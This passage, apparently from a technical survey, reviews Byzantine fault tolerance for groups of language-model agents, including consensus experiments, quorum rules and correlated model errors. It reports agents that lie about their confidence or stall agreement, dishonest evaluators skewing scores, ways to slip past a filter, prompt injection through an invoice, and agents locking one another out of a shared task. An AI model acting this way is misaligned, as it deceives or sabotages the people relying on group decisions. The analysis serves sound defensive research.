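The guarantee needs a well-connected network. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. If this holds and no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, in that agent's judgment, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Discarding answers also can't break the network into isolated parts.

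Seven agents that can all talk to one another meet this condition with F = 3, which is again more than the classical limit of two. SAC can exceed that limit because it doesn't guarantee agreement. Its agents may finish with different answers, and nothing certifies one of them as the group's decision. Xu and Ounis also say that SAC and similar methods are not consensus protocols in the fault-tolerance sense. A company that needs a single decision would still have to put the final answers to a vote with a proper quorum.

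In Lee and colleagues' tests, each liar sent an old answer to an unrelated question and, under CP-WBFT, claimed a confidence of 1. Each group had seven agents, four of them strong and honest. The other three were two weaker honest agents and one liar in the first four tests, and three liars in the last. The table shows how often a majority of the seven ended with the right answer when all of them could communicate.

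| Questions | Strong model | Liars | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 43% | 80% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500, a maths benchmark | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 47% | 74% |
| AIME 2025, a harder maths contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, another maths contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

CP-WBFT is advertised as surviving six faulty agents in seven, but it failed when just one of seven lied about its confidence, which is within the classical limit. On the AIME problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% before they exchanged answers to zero afterwards.

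SAC prevented most of the damage, and on MATH-500 it raised the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 72% and the weak agents' from 42% to 55%. But on HMMT-25 it did worse than a plain vote on the first answers would have. All four GPT-5.6-sol agents started with the right answer to every question, and they were a majority of the seven, so a plain vote would have scored 100%, while SAC scored 93%. SAC also uses more computing, since seven agents make 91 calls to a language model over six rounds, compared with seven calls for a plain vote.

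Any agent that could solve the problem itself could easily spot the liars in these tests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack, and that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own wrong one. A subtle mistake in a plausible solution would be a harder test, particularly if the receiving agents all run on the same model and tend to make that mistake themselves.

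### Combining many judges

DecentLLMs, the leaderless system by Jo and Park, has separate evaluators score the agents. Unlike SAC, it chooses a single winner, using the geometric median of the evaluators' scores. An agent can't raise its own score by sounding certain, but dishonest evaluators might raise it.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time. Jo and Park estimate 64% for a system that accepts a leader's answer with two thirds of the votes and 50% for one that needs only a majority. They estimated these figures without running the two systems, by assuming that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass, which with nine workers would be the fourth- or fifth-best. The comparison therefore shows how much an unlucky choice of leader can reduce accuracy, and the gap would be smaller with a better leader.

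For one question examined in detail, ten workers, one of them malicious, gave answers, and eight honest evaluators running on well-known models scored them. With one dishonest evaluator added, the winning answer was correct and scored 88 out of 100. But a wrong answer came fourth with 83, and a correct one scored only 56, so even honest evaluators did not reliably identify the correct answers.

Jo and Park then added more dishonest evaluators, which gave full marks to the malicious worker and zero to every other worker. The system still chose an honest worker's answer with six dishonest evaluators, but chose the malicious worker's answer with seven. Honest evaluators were still a majority, at eight of fifteen, but Jo and Park's stated condition allows at most six dishonest ones.

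The geometry suggests why a bare honest majority may not be enough. Each evaluator's five scores mark a point in five dimensions, and the geometric median settles as if every point pulled on it with equal strength. Seven dishonest evaluators that give identical scores hold the median at their shared point with a combined pull of seven. The eight honest evaluators disagree about the criteria, so they pull in slightly different directions and their combined pull can be less than seven. If each evaluator gave a single number, all eight would pull in the same direction and outweigh the seven. With the total scores from this example, an ordinary median would have given the best honest answer 66 and the malicious one 39, even with seven dishonest evaluators.

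The malicious answers in the test contained advertisements and altered numbers, and the honest evaluators marked them down heavily. Jo and Park warn that the method is more vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree widely, and suggest that the evaluators could discuss their scores first to reduce the differences. But models easily follow a mistaken majority, so that discussion might also spread an error. More precise scoring criteria would be safer.

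## "Can AI Agents Agree?": language models running the agreement themselves

In most of the designs above, ordinary software collects the agents' answers and works out the result. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can reach agreement themselves by reading one another's messages and deciding what to do next. To make the task as easy as they could, they asked the agents only to settle on a number and gave them no reason to prefer one number to another.

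### The number game

Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. Every round has three steps:

1. Each agent reads a summary of the previous round, which lists every agent's number and a shortened version of its reasons.
2. It sends everybody a number and a few sentences of explanation.
3. It looks at the new numbers and votes to stop or to continue.

The game stops when at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop, and it times out after 50 rounds. A run ends in valid consensus if all honest agents hold the same number when the game stops, and one of them started with that number. If the game stops in any other state, the consensus is invalid.

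The attackers are weaker than the traitors in the generals' problem. They can propose any number and give any reason for it, but they can't send different messages to different agents, because the simulator delivers the same message to everybody. They also can't block messages or pose as another agent.

A few lines of code would be enough for the honest agents to agree under these conditions. All the agents see the same list of numbers, so if the honest agents each take the median of the first list, they will all have the same number after one round, however many attackers there are.

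### Failures without attackers

Berdoz and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first ran the game 600 times with no attackers.

| Runs without attackers | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Groups of 4 agents | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 agents | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there are no attackers | 75.4% |
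| Qwen3-14B, told that there may be attackers | 59.1% |

The instructions may explain part of the difficulty. Each agent had to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help, but it had no rule for breaking ties. Sixteen random numbers rarely include a majority. If two agents hold 10 and 40 and each adopts the other's number, they still disagree. If both move to 25, they agree on a number that neither started with, which is invalid under the game's rules.

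The last two rows show the effect of mentioning attackers when there were none. The warning lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points and roughly doubled the time to agreement. Berdoz and colleagues describe the better prompt as leaving out any mention of attackers, but it tells the agents that there are none and that they should trust one another. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and a prompt that didn't mention attackers might fall in between.

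In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) found a similar effect in a different game. Four agents each broadcast one word and then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. An agent that chooses the hare always gets 3 points. One that chooses the stag gets 10 if the other three do too, and nothing otherwise. When El Mir and colleagues hid one of the other three messages from each agent and told it so, all four chose the stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four chose the stag in every round. The researchers suggest that agents who know a message is hidden start to worry about what its sender intends.

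The silent version also left out the number of players, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. With every message visible, the same wording change raised cooperation from 70% to 100%. Wording therefore accounts for some of the effect, but the drop from 70% to 5% among agents told about the restriction is still large. Unlike these agents, a program running PBFT follows the same steps regardless of how a prompt is worded.

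### Why the attackers only had to stall

Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four attackers beside eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of attackers. A single attacker made the success rate collapse. They report on their project page that many of the settings ended in timeouts. Invalid consensus remained rare, so the groups mostly lost liveness rather than safety, in the terms used for replicated systems.

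The stopping rule made a stalemate easy to cause. The table assumes that attackers never vote to stop.

| Attackers | All agents | Faults the classical bound allows | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The classical bound allows three attackers among twelve agents, so a group of twelve with four attackers exceeds it. Stopping the game then requires all eight honest agents to vote for it in the same round, so one honest agent that is still unsure can keep the game going until the deadline. The same is true with three attackers among eleven agents, which is within the bound.

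The threshold itself is reasonable. A PBFT-style protocol with eleven nodes also needs eight votes, so it can depend on every honest node if three are faulty. The protocol still finishes because correct nodes must support any valid request, whereas an agent that decides for itself how to vote can keep voting to continue.

One line in the honest agents' instructions may have made matters worse. It required all agents to propose the same number in order to win, although other lines required this only of the honest agents. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while an attacker kept proposing a different number.

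The attackers had little reason to try anything other than stalling, because their instructions said that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement and that voting to continue was "usually best". They might have caused more invalid outcomes by voting to stop early. If four attackers vote to stop, only four of the eight honest agents need to join them, so the game could end while the other honest agents still hold different numbers. The low rate of invalid consensus is therefore weak evidence that such groups are safe, and Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attack strategy.

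Even a perfect program couldn't guarantee valid consensus as this game defines it. Suppose nine agents announce nine different numbers, and one agent is an attacker that made its number up but otherwise behaves honestly. The others can't tell which agent is the attacker, so whatever number they choose might be the attacker's. The classical guarantee determines which value the honest agents choose only when they all start with the same one.

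### Where theory says that agreement is possible

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Instead of voting to stop, the agents exchanged numbers for a fixed number of rounds. They succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number, whatever it was. Some attackers pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Under the classical bound, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven attackers, because that makes 22 agents in total, and 22 is 3 × 7 + 1.

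The groups often failed well within that limit. Anand and Pappas point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists but not that any group of agents will find it. They then added a filter, written in ordinary code. If there are B attackers, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest numbers an agent has received and passes the rest to the model.

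Suppose there are two attackers and an agent receives 2, 3, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25, 48 and 49. The filter removes the two lowest and two highest numbers, leaving 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25. At most two of the nine numbers come from attackers, so any number above or below all the honest ones must be among those removed. An attacker's number can remain only if it lies within the honest range.

The table shows how often the agents agreed. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

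| Temperature | Filter | No attackers | 2 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | Yes | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Yes | – | 100% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the effect of the filter is far too large to be due to chance. With six attackers, the unfiltered agents failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

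The filter works without an exact count of attackers. When Anand and Pappas set it to remove six numbers from each end, the agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four attackers. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The improvement with no attackers suggests that part of the benefit comes from showing the model a narrower range of numbers.

The filter kept working beyond the classical bound, but only because the attackers proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and had not been told about it. Anand and Pappas warn that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. The theorem behind the filter also assumes that a fixed formula chooses each agent's next number. Here a language model still made that choice, so the results are encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

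### How far the result carries to stronger models

All three models in these number games are small. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller et al., 2025) tested stronger models on an easier task. Groups of 4 to 16 agents had to agree on 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network. There were no attackers, and the agents did not vote on whether to stop. Groups running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So language models can agree on something simple when everybody cooperates.

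They did worse at some other tasks that a protocol might require. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents elected exactly one leader 89% of the time. No model succeeded more than 62% of the time when neighbouring agents had to choose different roles from a short list.

Agreement is also harder when the agents have to work out the right answer together. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, which all had to report the same correct result. The average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. On the hardest problems, no group of 50 or more agents succeeded. The agents often gathered much of the information they needed but failed to combine it.

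Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests on newer models. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In another test, groups of four discussed a choice and then voted, and the right answer depended on facts that only individual members knew. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

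A third test gave three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent had first locked the others out.

A 2026 frontier model would therefore probably do much better than Qwen3-14B at the number game, at least without attackers. It might also recognize an attacker that only stalls. But none of these tests pits a group of frontier models against several attackers trying to prevent agreement. Even a success rate of 99% is low for a protocol. At that rate, if a company processed 1,000 invoices a day, its agents would fail to agree on about ten of them.

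### Letting code run the protocol

A company can avoid most of this risk by having ordinary code run PBFT and ask the model a single question, such as whether an invoice is genuine. The code signs the model's yes-or-no answer, sends it to the other nodes and counts the votes. The model can still be wrong about the invoice, but if it has no access to the code or the signing key, it can't vote twice, skip a step or accept two votes when three are required.

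When a language model runs the protocol itself, an honest mistake can count as a fault. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that agents communicate in natural language, which can be ambiguous, and that their failures can be "semantic and probabilistic". An honest agent that misreads a message and sends the wrong vote has departed from the protocol, so it counts toward the number of faulty agents the group can tolerate, just as an attacker would. If code runs the protocol, the same misreading can only change the agent's opinion.

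Aegean, a system that Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, divides the work in this way. Code elects a leader and runs the rounds, while the models only solve the problem:

1. The leader sends every agent the question and waits for answers from a majority.
2. It sends those answers, with the reasoning behind them, to all the agents, and each agent produces a revised answer.
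3. It repeats step 2 until enough agents have given the same answer for enough rounds in a row. With three agents, the default is two agents for two rounds.

The second condition is there because agents can change their answers after reading each other's reasoning. Suppose three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and the right answer is 13. A simple majority vote would return 17. If the first agent then reads the others' reasoning and switches to 13, Aegean restarts its count and accepts 13 if two agents still support it in the next round. On a set of school maths problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, while waiting for a second round gave about 98%, and waiting longer didn't improve on that.

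Aegean also cancels the remaining calls once enough agents agree, which saves time when some models are slow. On one set of competition problems, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 371 seconds. Compared with a system that waits for every agent, Aegean cut the average time by a factor of 1.2 to 20, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

Aegean's guarantees are much weaker than PBFT's. It tolerates agents that stop responding but not agents that lie, so a dishonest leader could return any answer. Aegean may also return several answers in turn, and it guarantees only that later ones are no worse than earlier ones.

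Even that promise depends on Ruan and colleagues' assumption that an agent that reads a set of answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The assumption failed in their own test. Reading DeepSeek-R1's answers raised Llama 3.1-8B's score on a set of competition problems from 3% to 54%, but DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70%, so on at least 16% of the problems Llama saw a correct answer and still gave a wrong one.

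Code can also prevent a group from getting stuck. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for describing who sends what to whom, and proves that workflows written in it can't deadlock, which would leave agents waiting for one another forever. In one example, two models decide separately whether a patient has sepsis, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. The proof doesn't ensure that the models ever agree or that each call to a model finishes, so the designer still has to decide what happens if the models disagree or a call doesn't finish.

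A language model can also write the protocol's code, as A-GREEMENT showed, but somebody has to check it. Before building their specialised system, Burgelin and colleagues asked a general coding agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to improve an existing consensus protocol over 20 rounds. The versions from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving clients even though a majority of the nodes still worked. Engineers can look for such a fault before anybody relies on the program and fix it permanently, whereas agents that improvise the protocol from a prompt can make a new mistake in every run.

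## AI modules voting on an action: shared errors in an honest quorum

When ordinary code runs the protocol, agents can't vote twice or miscount, but they can still be wrong about the question they are voting on. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose using the vote to catch wrong answers as well. They treat an AI model that errs or deceives as a Byzantine node, and let the system act only when enough other models agree.

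The design uses 3f + 1 models, called modules, to tolerate f faulty ones, so a system needs four modules to tolerate one fault. All the modules receive the same input and run in isolation. Each chooses from a short list of commands, such as "brake" or "continue", which makes their outputs easy to compare. The modules then agree on one command through PBFT or a similar protocol. A supervisor can restart or replace a module that the others repeatedly outvote.

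Four copies of one model could all make the same mistake, so deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules with different designs, training data, hardware and suppliers. Their precedent is the space shuttle, whose four main computers ran identical software while a fifth ran a separately written backup program. They also warn that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They report no experiments, so the case for the design depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

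### The plastic bag and the person

In one example, a self-driving car has five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The four outvote the fifth, and the car drives on.

deVadoss and Artzt present this as a success, because in their example the object really is a bag. But the car has only the votes to go on, and it would receive the same votes if the object were a person whom four modules had missed.

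The chance that the majority is wrong depends on how the modules fail. Suppose bags and people are equally common, and each of five modules independently mistakes one for the other 5% of the time. A four-to-one vote for "bag" is then wrong about once in 6,860 times. Now suppose four of the modules use cameras and the fifth uses radar. In 1% of encounters with a person, glare also makes all four camera modules report a bag. When the radar module casts the only vote for "person", the majority is now wrong 19% of the time.

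If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a bag, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is a person is above about one in a thousand. Given the same votes, it should drive on if the modules' errors are independent but brake if glare affects the modules together.

The number of alarms needed to stop the car matters too. The table assumes independent errors of 5% and five modules.

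| Alarms needed to brake | Chance of not braking for a person | Chance of braking for a bag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

Requiring a quorum doesn't settle which row applies. Five modules need a quorum of four for consistent decisions, so a three-to-two split produces no decision. PBFT can wait in such a case, but a car keeps moving while it waits, so the designer has to choose a default. If the car brakes unless four modules vote to continue, two alarms stop it. If it continues unless four modules vote to brake, stopping it takes four alarms, and the car fails to brake for a person about 750 times as often. deVadoss and Artzt describe a quorum as the conservative choice because the system acts only when the modules agree, but this is true only when doing nothing is safe.

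### When one objection should be enough

A single objection should block an action if a delay would do little harm, a mistake would be hard to undo, and somebody can check the objection. Deleting the only copy of a file meets these conditions, and so does paying a £40,000 invoice, because the company can check one agent's doubt by phoning the supplier.

A quorum is better than a veto when delay does harm or nobody can check the objection in time, because a veto would let one faulty module stop the system at any time. A car that brakes hard on any single alarm would stop for almost a quarter of plastic bags, possibly with a lorry close behind. A compromise is for the car to slow down and recheck after one alarm, and brake hard after two.

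Vetoes are hard to combine with fault tolerance. With four agents, a PBFT-style protocol moves on after three answers, and the missing one may be the only objection. To guarantee each agent a veto, the protocol must wait for all four answers, so one dead or malicious agent can block every decision. A company that wants a veto therefore needs a way to break deadlocks, such as a staff member who reviews every objection or missing answer and can overrule it. The nodes can then use PBFT to record that person's decision consistently.

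### When nobody objects

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case in which even a veto would not help. An operator asks to let a software account that can only read data alter part of a company's live system. Several AI agents review the request using the same evidence and policy. Each agent proves its identity, answers on time, signs one vote and sends everybody the same message. A quorum approves the change, which breaks a rule barring the account from the infrastructure's controls.

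He and Yu call an agent honest if it follows the protocol, whether or not its judgment is right. The honest quorum problem is that honest agents alone can produce a valid certificate for an invalid request.

They prove that no rule based only on votes can prevent this, because the agents might cast the same votes for a valid request as they mistakenly cast for an invalid one. To guarantee valid decisions, a company needs something more, such as a program that checks the request, evidence that is sufficient by itself, or a known limit on how many honest agents make the same mistake.

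He and Yu develop the last option with two "budgets" for honest agents' mistakes. The first, e, is the smallest number such that the chance of more than e honest agents approving an invalid request is at most a chosen level, δ. The second, u, limits unusable votes on valid requests in the same way, with its own chosen level, ε. A vote is unusable if the agent wrongly rejects the request, abstains, answers too late, or replies in a form that the system can't match with the other votes.

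With N agents, at most f attackers and a quorum of q, three conditions follow.

An invalid request can get f votes from the attackers and e from mistaken honest agents. To block it, the quorum must be larger than that:

q > f + e

Two conflicting decisions must share at least one honest voter, as in PBFT:

2q − N > f

A valid request must be able to pass even if the attackers stay silent and u honest votes are unusable:

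q ≤ N − f − u

He and Yu prove the same three conditions. Some quorum size satisfies all three if N is greater than both 2f + e + u and 3f + 2u. If e and u are zero and N is 3f + 1, the only possible size is the familiar 2f + 1.

The budget e doesn't appear in the second condition, because a mistaken honest agent still votes only once. Shared mistakes therefore lead all the nodes to record the same wrong decision, never conflicting ones.

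The third condition covers one request at a time. If two valid requests compete for the same place in the list, honest agents might split their votes so that neither request reaches the quorum. The system still needs a protocol such as PBFT to order the requests first.

### Ten agents, three attackers and a quorum of seven

Ten agents can tolerate three attackers with a quorum of seven. The table applies the three conditions to this group.

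| Purpose | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Block invalid requests | 7 > 3 + e | At most three shared wrong approvals |
| Prevent conflicting decisions | 4 > 3 | Nothing more |
| Approve valid requests | 7 ≤ 7 − u | No unusable votes |

If four of the seven honest agents make the same mistake, the three attackers can add their votes and pass the request, even though the group stays within its classical limit of three faulty agents.

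Raising the quorum to eight would stop the three attackers and four honest agents that share an error from approving a bad request, but the attackers could then block every valid request by staying silent. Even with a quorum of seven, if the attackers stay silent, a valid request needs approval from all seven honest agents. If each honest agent wrongly rejects 5% of valid requests, independently of the others, about 30% of valid requests would then fail.

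The risk of shared mistakes depends heavily on what the agents have in common. If each honest agent independently approves 5% of invalid requests, at least four of the seven will approve the same invalid request about 0.02% of the time. If four of them run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, that figure rises to at least 5%, about 250 times as high.

A company that is less worried about attackers can set f to 1 for the same ten agents, and a quorum of seven can then tolerate five shared wrong approvals and two unusable votes. Adding agents can also help, provided the new agents don't make the shared mistake. Fourteen agents with a quorum of nine can then tolerate three attackers, four shared wrong approvals and two unusable votes. If one mistake can affect every honest agent, e equals N − f, and the first condition requires more votes than there are agents.

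He and Yu compare two hypothetical groups of seven agents, each with one possible attacker. For seven copies of one model, e is 5 and u is 2, so the quorum must be seven to block invalid requests, but valid ones are sure of only four votes. For a mixed group, e is 2 and u is 1, and only a quorum of five works. The example illustrates the calculation, but it isn't evidence that mixing models lowers e, because the values are invented.

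To find out, a company would have to test its agents on invalid requests and count how many approve each one. He and Yu suggest that the results should typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if a model, tool or data source changes. Detecting rare failures takes large tests. If a group handles 300 invalid requests without exceeding its budget, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The invented example sets δ at 5%, which would allow one invalid request in twenty to exceed the budget. That is very lax for permissions to a live system, especially since attackers can search for requests that the agents misjudge.

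### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had the same hope for programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a large test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone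 several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of this happening at any point in the experiment would have been less than one in ten billion, even at the highest failure rates these figures allow. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately still make similar mistakes because they find the same parts of a problem hard. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

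The experiment is better evidence about program failures than about how the programs would vote. Each program produced 241 results per input, and an error in any of them counted as a failure. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input in different ways and still both decide correctly whether to launch.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Regardless of that dispute, experiments can't establish that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. More recently, three separately developed Ethereum programs shared a configuration error, which is another reason for caution.

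### How often language models fail together

Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two large sets of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among the 71 models in the first set, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models in the second, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

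Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies did not always err independently. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but they also shared more of them, so a vote is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

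Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied how shared errors affect a panel of AI models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

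Kohli converts the correlation between judges into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel has 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size has at most 2.6 effective votes. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

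Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree on. The models also chose "contradicts" too often, which may mean they share a different idea of contradiction from the human judges. Whether the models made errors or used a different definition matters little to a company, because if its agents all share a definition of "genuine invoice" that differs from its own, they will approve the same wrong invoices.

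The pattern also appears in more practical tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

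*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events account for part of the correlation in both groups, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone.

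Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). No vote could have chosen the right answer, because no model had proposed it. At least one model got each of 79 science questions right when they were multiple choice, but all of the models failed on ten of them when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often every model in a group fails at open-ended work.

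Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of 15 models, using a classifier that read each model's internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

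If two models each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 2.0%. A company therefore shouldn't replace an accurate agent with a much weaker one just to get a different supplier.

### Four modules with a common cause

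Chen also gives a simple model of shared failure that can be applied to deVadoss and Artzt's four modules. With probability π, a question defeats every module at once. Otherwise each module errs independently with probability a. The chance that all m modules are wrong is

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

The second part shrinks quickly as modules join, but π stays the same.

A bad action passes if a quorum of modules wrongly votes for it, even if the rest vote correctly. The table assumes each module is wrong 5% of the time. In the last column, one percentage point of that 5% comes from a cause the modules share.

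| Modules | Votes needed | Wrong approvals, independent errors | Wrong approvals, 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.05% | 1.03% |
| 4, one controlled by an attacker | 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.0006% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 67 | practically zero | 1.00% |

Four modules are still about five times as reliable as one, so the vote is worth having. But the common cause makes them about 21 times as likely to approve a bad action as independent modules would be, and adding more modules barely helps. He and Yu prove the general version of this limit. If a common cause leads a quorum of agents to approve the same invalid request, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the chance of that cause.

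### Counting wrong answers as crashes

The Six Sigma Agent, from the company Lyzr, relies on independence among its agents more than any other design in this section. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims that the system makes only 3.4 errors per million steps, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing. The system splits a job into small steps and gives each step to five agents, which may run on different models. A program groups answers with similar meanings and chooses the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the answers, the system adds agents, up to 13 in total.

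Patel and colleagues treat wrong answers as crash faults, because language models don't deliberately try to defeat the vote. They therefore use 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1. But unlike a crashed agent, a mistaken agent still votes. If two of five agents crash, the other three can still give the right answer even if one of them is late. If two agents are wrong and one of the other three is late, the vote is tied.

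Schneider gives a better argument for 2f + 1 nodes, which is that correct outputs will be in the majority once every node has the same input. The system still needs a trusted program to count the answers, and it works only if at most f agents are wrong. More than f can be wrong even when no model is malicious. For example, if an invoice contains hidden instructions, every agent that reads it may give the answer the sender wanted.

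Patel and colleagues explain in an appendix that they calculated their error rates with the binomial formula, so the figures are predictions that assume independent errors. For 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives 1.0 error per million, not the claimed 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target.

The system also rarely uses 13 agents, because three matching answers out of five make exactly 60%, which is enough to end the vote. On a yes-or-no question, at least three of five independent agents are wrong about 1,160 times per million, and the system accepts their answer without adding more agents. One of the paper's case studies describes adding agents after a three-to-two split. Even under that stricter rule, the system would accept wrong majorities of four or five about 30 times per million.

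Correlation makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues estimate that errors have a correlation of 0.08 when the agents run on different model families. With 13 agents, their formula for correlated errors then gives about 4,000 errors per million. That is much better than the 50,000 they assume for one agent, but more than 1,000 times the advertised rate. They conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 because they rearranged the formula incorrectly. When the formula is solved correctly, a design with 13 agents meets the target only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

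### When a different check beats another vote

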